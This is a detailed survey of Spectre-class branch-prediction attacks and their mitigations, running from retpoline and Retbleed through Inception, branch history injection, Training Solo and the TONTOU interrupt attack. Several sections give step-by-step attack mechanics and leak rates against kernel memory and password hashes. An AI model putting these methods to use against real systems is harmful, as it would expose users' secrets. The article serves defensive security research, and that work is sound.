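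Retpoline relies on two assumptions, set out in *Spectre Returns! Speculation Attacks using the Return Stack Buffer* (Koruyeh, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2018). Returns must take their predictions from the return stack buffer (RSB), not the branch target buffer, and attackers must be unable to put their own addresses into the RSB. Neither was documented as guaranteed on all chips. Intel's *Retpoline* says that some processor models needed new microcode to make their speculation predictable enough for the method. cyber.wtf's *In debt to Retpoline* (2018) raised the concern that wide use of retpoline would create technical debt for chip designers, since later processors would have to keep predicting returns the way the software expected.

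Turner knew of one weak point, which was that a processor's behaviour was "not well-specified" when the RSB ran out of entries. Turner therefore advised refilling the buffer when the processor enters the kernel or wakes from sleep. A protected program could also empty the buffer through its own nested function calls, but Turner considered this a corner case that would be harder to exploit and expected most programs to need no defence against it.

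### SpectreRSB and RSB stuffing

In July 2018 two teams challenged the second assumption by showing that ordinary programs can fill the RSB with chosen addresses. Koruyeh and colleagues called their attack SpectreRSB, and Maisuradze and Rossow (2018) published theirs in *ret2spec*.

The simplest method is to call a function and then change the return address on the stack, so that it no longer matches the copy in the RSB. Maisuradze and Rossow needed only one write to memory and no training of the predictor. An attacker's program can also leave addresses in the RSB for the next program on the same core. When that victim program resumes and executes a return, the processor transiently runs code at the address the attacker left. Maisuradze and Rossow used this to read keystrokes from another process, although they had written the victim program themselves to resemble a Linux command line.

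Koruyeh and colleagues examined six attack scenarios on two Intel machines. They leaked data within one process, between cooperating threads, and from an SGX enclave in which they had placed a suitable return. Attacks that ended in the kernel worked only after they disabled a protection that keeps the kernel from running code in user memory. They did not build the attack against a separate process. By their analysis, retpoline and Intel's microcode controls stopped none of the six.

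RSB stuffing stopped four of them. The operating system executes a series of harmless calls, 16 in Turner's version, on entry to the kernel or when it switches programs. A small loop that traps speculation follows each call. The system then moves the stack pointer back, so the program continues as if the calls had never happened, but the RSB now contains 16 safe addresses.

Linux already stuffed the RSB on some Intel chips, but only to keep them from falling back on the BTB when the RSB was empty. Maisuradze and Rossow described the protection against their attack as a coincidence. Koruyeh and colleagues recommended stuffing on all processors because they found it missing on older Core chips and on the Xeon chips common in cloud servers.

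Stuffing cannot help when attacker and victim share a process, because the operating system gets no chance to do it. In such an attack, Maisuradze and Rossow read memory outside Firefox's sandbox with 80% accuracy on average, after giving the browser a more precise timer.

SpectreRSB, disclosed in July 2018, was a related flaw that poisoned the return predictor instead of the BTB. It used the victim's ordinary returns, which retpoline had left unchanged. Retpoline still protected indirect jumps from a poisoned BTB, but the belief that attackers could not manipulate the return predictor was wrong.

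### AMD's cheaper alternative

AMD recommended a simpler rewrite for its own processors. The program loads the jump's destination into a register, executes the barrier instruction LFENCE to wait for the load to finish, and then jumps. The processor still predicts the destination, but the true one is already available, so it should detect a wrong prediction almost at once. AMD wrote in its guidance that the window for transient execution was "not large enough to be exploited". For years, Linux and widely used virtual machine software used this rewrite by default on AMD processors.

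Turner had rejected the LFENCE method in January 2018, arguing that a barrier could shorten the speculation but not prevent it. Milburn, Sun and Kawakami (2022), who worked at Intel, measured the speculation window in *You Cannot Always Win the Race*. Intel's partners wanted to know whether the method might suit Intel chips too.

A processor predicts a jump when it fetches the instruction, before executing it. Milburn and colleagues identified four causes of delay between prediction and execution. LFENCE removes the wait for the destination and the competition from earlier instructions, but not the time the jump itself takes to execute or delays from a second program on the same core.

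The researchers tested ten core designs, six from Intel and four from AMD. With the second thread idle, a gadget with a single memory access ran within the window more than 99% of the time on eight of them. Such a gadget leaks only a value already in a register. Their standard gadget for reading a secret from memory, two dependent accesses with a shift between them, never fit in the window. A version without the shift succeeded more than 99% of the time on AMD's Zen, Zen+ and Zen 2 and on one Intel design.

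The researchers then kept the second thread busy, mostly with jumps that competed for the same circuits. The standard gadget now succeeded on all seven designs that run two threads per core. It worked in 99% of attempts on Intel's Golden Cove, 21% on AMD's Zen 2 and 1% on AMD's Zen 3. *You Cannot Always Win the Race* also describes a working attack that read kernel memory on a Zen 2 machine. The attack required ordinary users to be able to load small programs into the Linux kernel, which recent versions no longer allow by default. A helper program also gave it a kernel address that a real attacker would have to find.

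AMD confirmed the core of the flaw in its advice, though the Intel employees who reported it had an obvious interest in finding one. In February 2022 AMD independently told Linux developers that two dependent accesses could fit in the speculation window. It also submitted patches that made retpoline the default on its chips. The LFENCE method was an incomplete fix because it failed against the attack it was designed to stop. Its makers had assumed the window was too short to matter.

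### Retbleed

AMD moved to retpoline in March 2022. That July, Wikner and Razavi (2022) presented *RETBLEED*, which showed that the first of retpoline's two assumptions was false on both Intel and AMD chips, because returns do not always take their predictions from the RSB.

On Intel chips, the attack needs a long chain of function calls. If the RSB has 16 entries and a system call leads the kernel 20 calls deep, the last 16 calls push out the return addresses of the first four. On the way back, the processor predicts 16 returns correctly. The buffer is then empty, so affected Intel chips take the next prediction from the BTB. Stuffing the RSB on entry to the kernel does not prevent this, because the kernel's own calls have since replaced the safe entries.

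The attacker poisons the BTB by having an ordinary program jump to an address in kernel memory. The program isn't allowed to run code there, so the jump causes a fault, but by then the BTB has recorded the destination. The program recovers from the fault and makes the system call. When the kernel reaches the unprotected return, the processor follows the poisoned prediction to a disclosure gadget.

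On AMD's Zen 1, Zen 1+ and Zen 2 chips, the attack works with a call chain of any length. If an attacker's jump shares a BTB entry with a kernel return, the processor treats the return as an indirect jump. Wikner told Dark Reading (*Researchers Devise New Speculative Execution Attacks Against Some Intel, AMD CPUs*) that every return on AMD was exploitable, while on Intel the team had to search for sufficiently deep call chains. The tool they built for that search found many suitable returns in the Linux kernel.

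Retbleed read kernel memory at 219 bytes per second on Intel's Coffee Lake and 3.9 kilobytes per second on AMD's Zen 2. Tenable's *CVE-2022-29901* lists Intel's sixth- to eighth-generation processors as affected.

Retbleed sidestepped retpoline on Intel chips. Retpoline still protected the jumps it had replaced, but the attacker reached the poisoned BTB through other returns. On AMD chips, retpoline was an incomplete fix, because the return inside a retpoline could itself take a poisoned prediction, so even the jumps it had replaced could still be attacked.

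The Intel half was hardly surprising, since both Turner and Canella et al. had pointed to the empty buffer in 2018. The mistake was judging deep call chains too rare in practice to be worth defending against.

### Call-depth tracking and jmp2ret

The first remedy for Intel chips was a hardware control called Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS), which stops the kernel from using predictions that ordinary programs have trained. Ubuntu's *Retbleed* recommends enabling it on Skylake-generation chips that lack the newer built-in version, eIBRS. On those chips, the kernel has to switch IBRS on at every entry. According to SC Magazine's *New Spectre-type Retbleed vulnerability drops*, Wikner and Razavi measured an overhead of 39% for the Intel patches and 14% for AMD's. SecurityWeek gave a conflicting figure of up to 28% for the fixes together.

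Thomas Gleixner and Peter Zijlstra, two Linux developers at Intel and its subsidiary Linutronix, looked for a fix with less overhead. Phoronix's *Retbleed* reports that they proposed call-depth tracking, in which the kernel refills the RSB before it can run empty. The kernel stores a 64-bit value for each logical processor. Each call shifts the value right by five bits, filling the space with ones, and each return shifts it left by five bits, filling the space with zeros. After a long chain of calls the value is all ones, so it reaches zero on the 13th return. The kernel then refills the RSB, which still has three entries left if it holds 16.

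The test for zero is a conditional branch, which processors also predict. A reader of LWN's *Stuffing the return stack buffer* (2022) asked why the processor would not speculate past the test. An attacker who could mistrain that branch at the right moment might skip the refill, though this is much harder than poisoning an unprotected return.

AMD responded with jmp2ret, which replaces every return in the kernel, including those inside retpolines, with a direct jump to one shared return (Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi, 2023, *Inception*). The kernel then has only one return to protect. Each time the processor enters the kernel, it first runs the bytes at that return's address as part of an instruction that isn't a branch, which clears any poisoned BTB entry for the return.

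The method relies on two assumptions that turned out to be wrong: that an entry cleaned on the way into the kernel stays clean until the kernel uses it, and that a false prediction can do harm only at the return.

### Phantom: predictions without a branch

The AMD half of Retbleed pointed to a more general problem. To keep its pipeline full, an AMD Zen processor consults the BTB before it has decoded the next instruction. It therefore has to predict whether the instruction is a jump, a call, a return or simple arithmetic, as well as the destination of any branch. Wikner, Trujillo and Razavi called the resulting errors Phantom speculation, and AMD calls them Branch Type Confusion.

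An attacker can therefore make the processor "jump" from an instruction that adds two numbers. The processor corrects the mistake once its decoder identifies the real instruction, much sooner than it would correct a mispredicted return. On Zen 1, Zen 1+ and Zen 2, the processor still has time to execute some instructions at the false destination. AMD originally said that Zen 3 and Zen 4 were immune, but later work showed that these chips fetch and decode instructions at the false destination without executing them.

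Phantom was related to the flaw that jmp2ret addressed. jmp2ret protected returns from a poisoned BTB, but the BTB could also cause wrong predictions at instructions that software could not sensibly replace. The failed assumption was that only branches need protection from branch prediction. AMD disclosed an undocumented setting on Zen 2 that suppresses predictions on non-branch instructions, and Linux enabled it by default. Zen 1 and Zen 1+ had no such setting.

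### Inception

Retpoline, RSB stuffing and jmp2ret are all designed to stop an attacker who poisons a predictor before the kernel starts to run. Inception, published on 8 August 2023, poisons the RSB while the kernel is running, during transient execution.

The attack depends on a variant of Phantom in which the processor predicts a call where there is none and pushes a return address onto the RSB before decoding the instruction. Suppose A is an ordinary kernel instruction that runs during a system call, and B is a kernel address immediately before a disclosure gadget.

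1. The attacker's program executes a jump that shares a BTB entry with A and leads to B. The processor will now predict that A is a jump to B.
2. The program executes a call that shares a BTB entry with B and also leads to B. The processor will now predict that B is a call to itself.
3. The attacker makes a system call, and the kernel reaches A. The processor follows the prediction to B and pushes the address after B, where the gadget begins, into the RSB. The predicted call leads back to B, so the processor pushes the same address again and again.
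4. The decoder identifies A as an ordinary instruction, and the processor goes back to it. The false addresses remain in the RSB.
5. A later return in the kernel takes one of them as its prediction and runs the gadget.

The repetition in step 3 is necessary because AMD's return predictor can recover from a few false entries. On Zen 4, the next eight returns still used good entries, but the attacker controlled the 16 after those. Zen 1 and Zen 2 used the false addresses only if the attacker overwrote all 31 entries in the RSB, and the loop could overwrite only 18. But these chips cut the RSB to 15 entries per thread when two threads are active, so Trujillo and colleagues ran a second program alongside the attack.

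On a Zen 4 machine with every mitigation enabled, Inception leaked 39 bytes per second with 93.5% accuracy. It found the administrator's hashed password in six of ten attempts, in a median time of 40 minutes. On Zen 2 it leaked 126 bytes per second and found the password in all ten attempts, usually in under 12 minutes. The researchers could also redirect returns on Zen 3, but they found no usable gadget in the kernel version they tested, so they did not complete an attack. On Intel chips they could not plant RSB entries in this way.

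Inception sidestepped jmp2ret. The kernel had cleaned the shared return's BTB entry as intended, but the attacker regained control of that return through the RSB. Inception also got past the new setting on Zen 2 and automatic IBRS on Zen 4. Trujillo and colleagues think these two protections stop the processor from executing code at a false destination but not from consulting the BTB and updating the RSB.

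This failure, too, had a precedent in 2018. Koruyeh and colleagues listed transient calls as one of four ways to corrupt the RSB and noted that the return address stays in the buffer after the processor discards the call. They did not use the method, and their advice on RSB stuffing did not cover it.

### Flushing everything, or Safe RET

Trujillo and colleagues concluded that "creative spot mitigations continue to fall short in face of newer attacks". They tested a broader defence, which clears the branch predictor on every entry to the kernel using a command called the Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier (IBPB). They measured how much this slowed the machine with UnixBench, a set of 12 tests. An overhead of 100% means that the machine does half as much work in the same time.

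| Chip | Overhead, single-core | Overhead, multi-core | Cycles per flush | Clears direct branches too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 239.2% | 198.4% | 8,803 | Yes |
| Zen 1+ | 226.6% | 183.1% | 8,196 | Yes |
| Zen 2 (server model) | 128.6% | 93.1% | 1,306 | Yes |
| Zen 3 | 35.05% | 29.35% | 738 | No |
| Zen 4 | 59.90% | 87.33% | 962 | No |

The low overhead on Zen 3 and Zen 4 made the researchers suspicious. They found that the command cleared only indirect branches on those chips, so an attacker could still carry out Inception with direct ones. A full flush there required new microcode.

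Xen is a program that runs virtual machines. In 2022, before Inception was known, its developers made the flush (IBPB on entry) their default because they expected jmp2ret to prove inadequate. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the flush removed the predictions that Inception needs, although a second thread on a Zen 1 core could still plant new ones afterward. The flush was a broader fix than jmp2ret, but it slowed these chips more than most users would accept.

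AMD instead recommended Safe RET, which applies the retpoline trick to every return in the kernel:

1. Where a function would return, it jumps to a shared piece of code, as with jmp2ret.
2. That code makes a call, which pushes a fresh address into the RSB and onto the stack. The fresh address leads to an instruction that stops speculation.
3. The called code removes the fresh address from the stack, so that the function's true return address is on top again.
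4. The called code executes a return. The processor predicts the fresh address from the RSB and stops there, then reads the true address from the stack and continues correctly.

Any false addresses from Inception are still in the RSB, but the return uses the newest entry, which the kernel has just written. The kernel also has to keep the attacker from poisoning the BTB entries for the Safe RET code, so it clears them when execution enters the kernel. Researchers got past Safe RET in 2026 with an attack that uses interrupts.

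Safe RET is an instance fix, because the processor still updates its predictors from instructions that it later discards. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that hardware could remove this cause either by updating the predictors only after an instruction is confirmed, or by keeping a separate copy for transient work and discarding that copy after a wrong guess. Their results suggest that Intel already keeps such a copy of the RSB, which has only 16 or 32 entries. The BTB has thousands, and the researchers doubt that manufacturers would pay for a second one.

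## Case reports on isolated branch predictors: branch history injection to the 2026 attacks

Retpoline and its successors change the kernel's code, which slows the kernel down. Chip makers therefore tried to solve the problem in the predictor, by separating predictions created by the kernel from those created by programs. Researchers bypassed this isolation in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Some attacks exploited hardware defects. Others succeeded even though the isolation worked as designed, because the attacker got the kernel itself to create the harmful prediction.

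### IBRS, eIBRS and IBPB

The original IBRS, which shields the kernel from predictions that ordinary programs have trained, slows the system because the kernel must switch it on at every entry. With Enhanced IBRS (eIBRS), which Intel built into its chips from Cascade Lake onward, the kernel switches it on only once, at startup. The processor then distinguishes four modes: the kernel and ordinary programs on the real machine, and the kernel and ordinary programs inside a virtual machine. Arm has a similar feature called CSV2, and AMD has Automatic IBRS.

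Intel has published little about how eIBRS works. *Branch History Injection* (Barberis, Frigo and colleagues) models it as a label on each entry in the branch target buffer (BTB). In this model, if an ordinary program trains the processor to predict that a jump leads to address 9000, the processor labels the resulting entry as the program's. The processor then doesn't use that entry to predict a kernel jump, even one that would otherwise match.

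Operating systems can also run IBPB, the command that discards learned predictions, when a core switches from one process or virtual machine to another. The eIBRS labels don't separate the two because they have the same privilege.

Software makers soon relied on the new hardware. By version 5.14, Linux used eIBRS instead of retpoline on the Intel chips that had it. Newer builds of Windows did the same, as did the virtual machine software Xen and KVM.

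AMD's isolation was stricter than Intel's. Wiebing and Giuffrida tested Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips in *Training Solo* and found that the processor fetched code at the predicted destination of a kernel jump but never executed it. AMD had in effect switched off speculation at the kernel's indirect jumps, while Intel kept it for speed. AMD's older chips used retpoline for these jumps. As a result, most of the attacks on isolation affected Intel.

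### Branch history injection

To predict an indirect jump, the processor looks up an entry using the jump's address and the branch history buffer (BHB), its record of the recent path through the program. Barberis and colleagues found in 2022 that eIBRS isolated the entries but not the history, so when a program called the kernel, the kernel's first predictions depended on history the program had written.

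The researchers suspected that Intel had left the history shared to improve performance. Every system call enters the kernel through the same short piece of code, so only the program's earlier path can help the processor guess which kernel function comes next.

A simplified example shows why sharing it is dangerous. Suppose the processor finds an entry by adding the jump's address to a number that represents the history:

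1. A kernel jump at address 30 runs with history 45 and leads to a disclosure gadget. The processor stores this destination in entry 75.
2. The attacker's program takes a path that produces history 25, then makes a system call.
3. The kernel reaches a different jump, at address 50. The processor adds 50 and 25, looks up entry 75 and transiently runs the gadget.

The kernel created entry 75, so the entry has the right label and eIBRS allows the kernel to use it. Because the attacker must rely on entries the kernel created, they can send the kernel only to places where one of the kernel's own jumps already leads.

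The real lookup function is more complicated, but the researchers did not need to know it because they could try random histories until two jumps matched. The chance of a match, p, was 1 in 2^14 per attempt on one predictor design and 1 in 2^17 on another. The chance of at least one match in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which for the first design is 39% after 8,000 attempts and 86% after 32,000. On chips that record the last 66 branches, the attacker needed to control only the oldest eight, so the attack could reach jumps well inside the kernel.

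The researchers built the gadget with eBPF, a Linux facility that let ordinary users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Their attack read kernel memory on an Intel Core i7-10700K at 160 bytes per second, with an error rate of about 1%. Preparation took about 35 seconds, including 13 seconds to find a matching history.

They then tested whether isolating the history as well would stop the attack. In a second version, an eBPF program produced the history inside the kernel, so nothing crossed the boundary between program and kernel. This version leaked data at the same rate as the first.

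Branch history injection bypassed eIBRS. The kernel's predictor entries stayed isolated, but the attacker could choose among them by manipulating the branch history. Linux developers responded by barring ordinary users from eBPF by default, which Intel recommended along with barriers in front of potential gadgets. Intel also offered a hardware control for newer chips, BHI_DIS_S, that stops a program's history from selecting the kernel's predictions, and a software sequence for older chips that clears the history. Arm published five remedies for different chip designs. Barberis and colleagues wanted a return to retpoline, which avoids indirect branch prediction.

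### The native version

Barring users from eBPF removed the gadget that the published attack used, but left the branch history shared. This was enough only if the kernel's own code contained no usable gadget. Barberis and colleagues had found 1,177 candidates there but had not established whether any of them worked. Intel's researchers then checked by hand the eight simplest candidates from a larger search. They rejected six because an attacker could not reach them and two because of limits on what they could leak. Linux developers decided against clearing the history, reasoning that eBPF was "the only known real-world BHB attack vector".

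In 2024 Wiebing, de Faveri Tron and colleagues showed in *InSpectre Gadget* that this was a mistake. Earlier searches had looked for code resembling the textbook gadget or had returned long lists for people to check. The team's tool uses symbolic execution, which follows code with unknowns in place of actual values, to work out which conditions an attacker would have to meet. It also accounts for known exploitation tricks. For example, a gadget that loads eight secret bytes at once leaves too many possible values to test, unless the attacker already knows seven of the bytes. Then only 256 possibilities remain, and the attacker can move along by one byte and repeat the process.

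The tool found 1,511 gadgets in the Linux kernel that could transmit a secret. It also found 2,105 places near the start of kernel functions where the code jumps to an address the attacker can control. An attacker can use these jumps to reach gadgets that are otherwise out of reach. The researchers examined 20 of these places, chosen at random, and judged all 20 exploitable. They also built a working attack that did not use eBPF and read kernel memory at 3.5 kilobytes per second on recent Intel chips.

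The eBPF restriction was therefore an instance fix, and the native attack bypassed it. Intel then advised software makers to turn on BHI_DIS_S on chips that have it and to clear the branch history in software on those that don't. Linux developers also hardened the jump that selects the function for each system call, which was a convenient target because it runs soon after the kernel takes over.

The team also attacked FineIBT, an optional defence that checks a label whenever the kernel makes an indirect call. The processor can speculate past the label check just as it can past a bounds check. When a second program slowed the check, the attack leaked 18 bytes per second on a Core i9-13900K.

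### A barrier that kept some predictions

Wikner reported in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (October 2024) that the IBPB barrier did not discard all old predictions on two Intel core designs, Golden Cove and Raptor Cove. Wikner trained jumps and returns in a test program, ran the barrier, and counted how often the processor still followed the old predictions. It never did so for jumps, but it did so 155 times in 1,000 rounds for returns under a changed history. The cause was faulty microcode, which Intel had corrected earlier that year.

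Wikner used the defect to attack a Linux helper program that checks administrator passwords. The helper loads the scrambled passwords into memory before the user types anything, so the attacker did not need to know a password. The helper did not use the IBPB barrier, and Wikner found hardly any programs that did, apart from Google Chrome. Even if the helper had used the barrier, the faulty microcode would have made it ineffective.

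On some AMD chips, Wikner and Kaveh Razavi found another incomplete fix, with a different cause. They could still read privileged memory when the kernel ran IBPB on every entry, the slower alternative to Safe RET, because the command as defined did less than this use required.

### Training Solo

Wiebing and Giuffrida argued in May 2025 that isolation would not work even if manufacturers implemented it without such defects. They assumed perfect isolation and looked for ways to make the kernel mistrain its own predictor. Barberis and colleagues had already done this in 2022, but only with eBPF programs, which ordinary users could no longer load. The 2025 paper describes three ways to do it without eBPF.

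Linux still lets every program install simple filters that decide which system calls it may make. Browsers and container software depend on these filters, so Linux can't withdraw them as it did with eBPF. A filter cannot contain a gadget, but each condition in it becomes a branch in the kernel. An attacker who varies the arguments of a system call can decide which of these branches the kernel takes, and so control the branch history from inside the kernel. Clearing the history on entry to the kernel does not help because the filter runs afterwards. The attack read kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes per second, and the researchers tested it on Intel's Tiger Lake and Lunar Lake chips.

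When the processor does not use the history, it predicts from part of the jump's address, so two kernel jumps whose addresses match in that part share a prediction. The researchers estimated a 0.01% to 0.14% chance, depending on the chip, that the main kernel code in a given build contains an exploitable pair. They expected that an attacker with thousands of target machines would find one, but they did not build an attack.

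**Through direct branches.** On some Intel chips, direct branches affect the prediction of indirect ones. Nobody expected this, because a direct branch has its destination written into the instruction. In the more serious case, which Intel calls Indirect Target Selection (ITS), the indirect jump has to lie in the lower half of a 64-byte block of memory and the direct branch in the upper half of a corresponding block. An attack based on ITS leaked 15 kilobytes per second on Comet Lake and 17 on Rocket Lake. It found the administrator's scrambled password in 60 seconds on average.

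ITS also broke the isolation itself, because IBPB left some direct-branch entries in place and one process could again mistrain another. After the researchers reported the flaw, Intel found that on some chips it also let a virtual machine influence the software hosting it. The researchers confirmed this on Comet Lake and leaked the host's memory at 8.5 kilobytes per second. A related flaw in Intel's newer Lion Cove cores also got past IBPB.

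The history attack is the best evidence that perfect isolation is insufficient. It needed only a processor that learns from the kernel's own branches and a kernel that lets users influence those branches. The much faster ITS attack depended on behaviour that Intel treated as a hardware flaw, which a better chip would not have. The history attack may not be limited to the filters, since VUSec's web page for *Training Solo* reports that Google researchers have since described kernel code that might produce matching histories without any filter.

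Vendors responded to each route differently. For the history attack, Intel created an instruction, the Indirect Branch History Fence, which the kernel can run after a filter. For older chips, it recommended the software clearing sequence. For ITS, Linux developers and Intel moved vulnerable jumps into the upper halves of their blocks, and new microcode repaired IBPB. Another microcode update stopped direct branches from training indirect ones on Lion Cove. Vendors recommended nothing further against matching addresses. AMD considered the techniques "not applicable" to its products, according to *Security Center*, a page where the hardware maker MiTAC Computing passes on AMD's notices.

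Only the Lion Cove update removed a cause. The history fence protects only the code where developers insert it, so Wiebing and Giuffrida concluded that Spectre attacks on indirect branches had entered a "gadget-oriented mitigation era". Developers would have to find and protect individual pieces of code, as they already did for bounds checks.

### Branch Privilege Injection and VMScape

Two attacks from ETH Zurich in 2025 exploited gaps in the isolation. The first, Branch Privilege Injection, was published in May and exploited a delay in recording predictions. Trujillo and Yan explain in *TONTOU* that Intel chips update the predictor asynchronously, so an update can take effect some time after the branch that caused it. If the processor switches from the program to the kernel in the meantime, a prediction that the program trained can get the kernel's label. Intel corrected this with a microcode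 update. eIBRS was an incomplete fix in the strict sense, because it failed to stop a program from training the kernel's predictions directly.

VMScape, published in September, let a virtual machine attack its host. The hardware protected the host's kernel from predictions made inside a virtual machine, but according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, this was only "the most obvious case". A host also runs ordinary programs for its guests, such as QEMU, which simulates their disks and network cards. A malicious guest could influence such a program's predictions and read its memory. MiTAC Computing relays AMD's notice that chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5 were potentially affected. Linux developers added an IBPB before the host returns from a guest to a program like QEMU. VMScape was a sibling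 flaw, because the earlier protection covered the host's kernel but not its programs.

### Branch Target Reuse

A prediction can also remain after the code it was made for is deleted. Browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel contain just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which turn a program into machine code while it runs. When the program is no longer needed, the compiler reuses that program's memory for another. The processor ensures that it does not run the deleted code, but it may keep predictions that lead to that code's address.

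VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (September 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker installs and runs a kernel filter of the kind used in Training Solo, so that the processor records where the filter begins. The attacker then removes it and installs another filter over the same memory. The old starting point now falls in the middle of an instruction. If the processor jumps there transiently, it reads the bytes from the wrong position and runs different instructions from those the compiler produced. The attacker chooses constants in the second filter so that these unintended instructions form a disclosure gadget.

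The attack leaked 8 bytes per second on recent Intel chips. To save time, it followed the kernel's list of running programs to the one holding the administrator's hashed password. VUSec also bypassed an optional Linux setting that disguises constants in filters.

The same weakness exists outside the kernel. VUSec built a partial demonstration in Firefox's JavaScript engine and estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes per second. In Oracle's GraalVM, which can confine untrusted code, the engine's own activity overwrote the old predictions before the researchers could use them.

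Neither eIBRS nor the usual IBPB applies here, because the same kernel creates the prediction and later follows it. Linux now runs IBPB on all cores before it reuses memory that held an earlier filter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 5.5 out of 10 and notes that the kernel skips this IBPB if a retpoline already protects the jump to the filter. Oracle also deployed a mitigation. The processor makers replied that software should use the existing means of preventing the attack. The Linux change is therefore an instance fix, since every other maker of a JIT compiler must fix the problem separately.

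### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

Trujillo, who had worked on Inception, and Mengjia Yan, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for an assumption that many of these fixes share and presented the result in August 2026. Some fixes, including eIBRS, return stack buffer (RSB) stuffing, jmp2ret and the sequence that clears the history, clean or isolate the predictor once, when the kernel takes over. Others, such as retpoline and Safe RET, put a harmless address on top of the RSB immediately before each protected return.

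In either case some time passes before the kernel uses the prediction, and all these fixes work only if nothing harmful reaches the predictor during that time. Trujillo and Yan call attacks on this gap TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use". By their definition, Inception was already such an attack, because it planted false return addresses after the kernel had cleaned the predictor on entry. So were some of the Training Solo attacks. Safe RET, a fix for Inception, moved the cleaning much closer to the return but left a gap of two instructions.

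The researchers used interrupts to get into the gap. A processor constantly pauses its work to handle a timer, a key press or a network packet, then resumes. Linux lets any program set timers with a resolution of one nanosecond, so an attacker can set a timer, make a system call, and hope that the interrupt arrives after the kernel has cleaned the predictor but before it uses the prediction. The kernel's interrupt code is not malicious, but its calls and branches change the predictor's state.

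#### Tests on four chips

The researchers first measured how often they could make an interrupt arrive during a short system call. They then tested whether the interrupt could cause a wrong prediction that ran a gadget.

| Chip | Protection tested | Interrupts that arrived during the system call (best setting) | Attempts that ran the gadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 97% | 0.75% |
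| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | 99% | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Software sequence that clears the history | 11% | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | BHI_DIS_S | 45% | 0.22% |

On the Intel chips, the interrupt affects the history. If the same interrupt arrives before two different kernel jumps, it leaves a similar history before both, and the second jump can pick up the first one's prediction. The attacker needs to know only that the history repeats, not what it is.

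On the AMD chips, an interrupt alone is of little use to an attacker because the addresses it leaves in the RSB lead back into the interrupt code. Trujillo and Yan therefore combined it with Inception, which fills the RSB with an address of the attacker's choice while the interrupt code runs. When the interrupt ends, the Safe RET sequence continues to its return, but the harmless address is no longer on top of the RSB. The attack failed on Zen 4 because Inception did not overwrite the newest entries there. Researchers later found a way to overwrite all of them under certain conditions, so the zero in the table doesn't prove that Zen 4 is safe.

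These percentages come from favourable conditions. The researchers added their own test code, including the gadget, to the kernel, and on Intel they lengthened the gap by having the kernel copy 8,192 bytes. The Intel results show that the protections can fail, but they do not show a leak from an ordinary kernel.

The Arrow Lake result was unexpected because earlier work had found that BHI_DIS_S makes the processor ignore the history in the kernel completely. Trujillo and Yan repeated the test on an older Raptor Lake chip and got no wrong predictions. They suspect that Intel changed how the control works between generations. Wiebing and Giuffrida had seen something similar on Lunar Lake, where a protection that Intel described as equivalent to BHI_DIS_S let the kernel use the history again after enough branches.

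#### A complete attack on Zen 2

The researchers built a full attack only on Zen 2, against Linux 6.14 with its default protections and no added gadget. On that processor, the gap in Safe RET is six bytes of code, which normally run in tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. To lengthen that time, a second program on the same core kept pushing the six bytes out of the cache, forcing the processor to fetch them again.

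Between 5% and 12% of the interrupts then arrived in the gap. The attacker also needed to control two registers at that moment, which happened in about 2% of cases. The researchers ran the attack on all eight cores at once to make up for the low rate.

The attack first had to find the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomizes each time the machine starts. This step succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of 548 seconds. The attack then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. In a separate test, it located the file of scrambled passwords in five of ten attempts, with an average running time of 18 minutes.

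Safe RET still stops the original Inception attack, so TONTOU is better described as a way around the fix than as proof that the fix was incomplete. The distinction is small, though, because TONTOU poisons the same predictor by the same method and changes only the timing.

#### Three responses

The researchers informed AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026 and Arm on 21 April. AMD and Intel confirmed the behaviour but drew different conclusions.

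AMD's engineers fixed the flaw in Linux with a change that The Hacker News (2026) dates to 2 June. If an interrupt arrives during the Safe RET sequence, the kernel now adjusts the registers as if the sequence had already finished and avoids executing a return instruction after the interrupt. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), a bulletin of 6 August, lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the issue to how Linux implements Safe RET. It says the researcher demonstrated the behaviour on Zen 1 and Zen 2, whereas the paper reports tests on Zen 2 and Zen 4. The bulletin does not name the Linux change or assign the flaw a CVE number, so, as The Hacker News pointed out, administrators would need to know the change's title to check whether their machines have it.

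Intel paid the researchers a bonus but did not consider a fix necessary. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) describes the behaviour as related to branch history injection and to attacks in which the kernel trains itself, both of which its existing guidance covers. Intel added that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. The Hacker News found no mention of interrupts in the guidance. Trujillo and Yan told the publication that they believe a complete attack on Intel is possible, since earlier work found suitable gadgets in the kernel.

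Arm told the researchers that this was "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. It later told The Hacker News that some of its processors may show aspects of the behaviour, but that an attacker would not get direct, deterministic control over the predicted destination. The researchers did not test any Arm chips.

Intel is right that nobody has demonstrated a leak on its chips, and an attacker would face real obstacles there. Its claim that existing guidance covers the problem is less convincing, because the wrong predictions occurred with Linux's default protections switched on. The obvious remedy, clearing the history again after each interrupt, could make the attack more reliable on older Intel chips, because the kernel would then continue from an identical history every time, which is what the attacker wants. On newer chips, the researchers expect the Indirect Branch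 History Fence to work if the kernel runs it just before returning from an interrupt. Blocking interrupts during the gap would be impractical for fixes that clean the predictor only on entry, because the kernel would have to keep interrupts blocked for most of the time it runs.

### What the leak rates mean

The table converts the published rates into the time needed to read one 4,096-byte page of memory, counting a kilobyte as 1,000 bytes.

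| Attack | Processor | Rate per second | Time for one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch history injection, 2022 | Intel Comet Lake | 160 bytes | 26 seconds |
| Native branch history injection, 2024 | Recent Intel | 3.5 kilobytes | 1.2 seconds |
| Training Solo, through the history, 2025 | Intel Tiger Lake and Lunar Lake | 1.7 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
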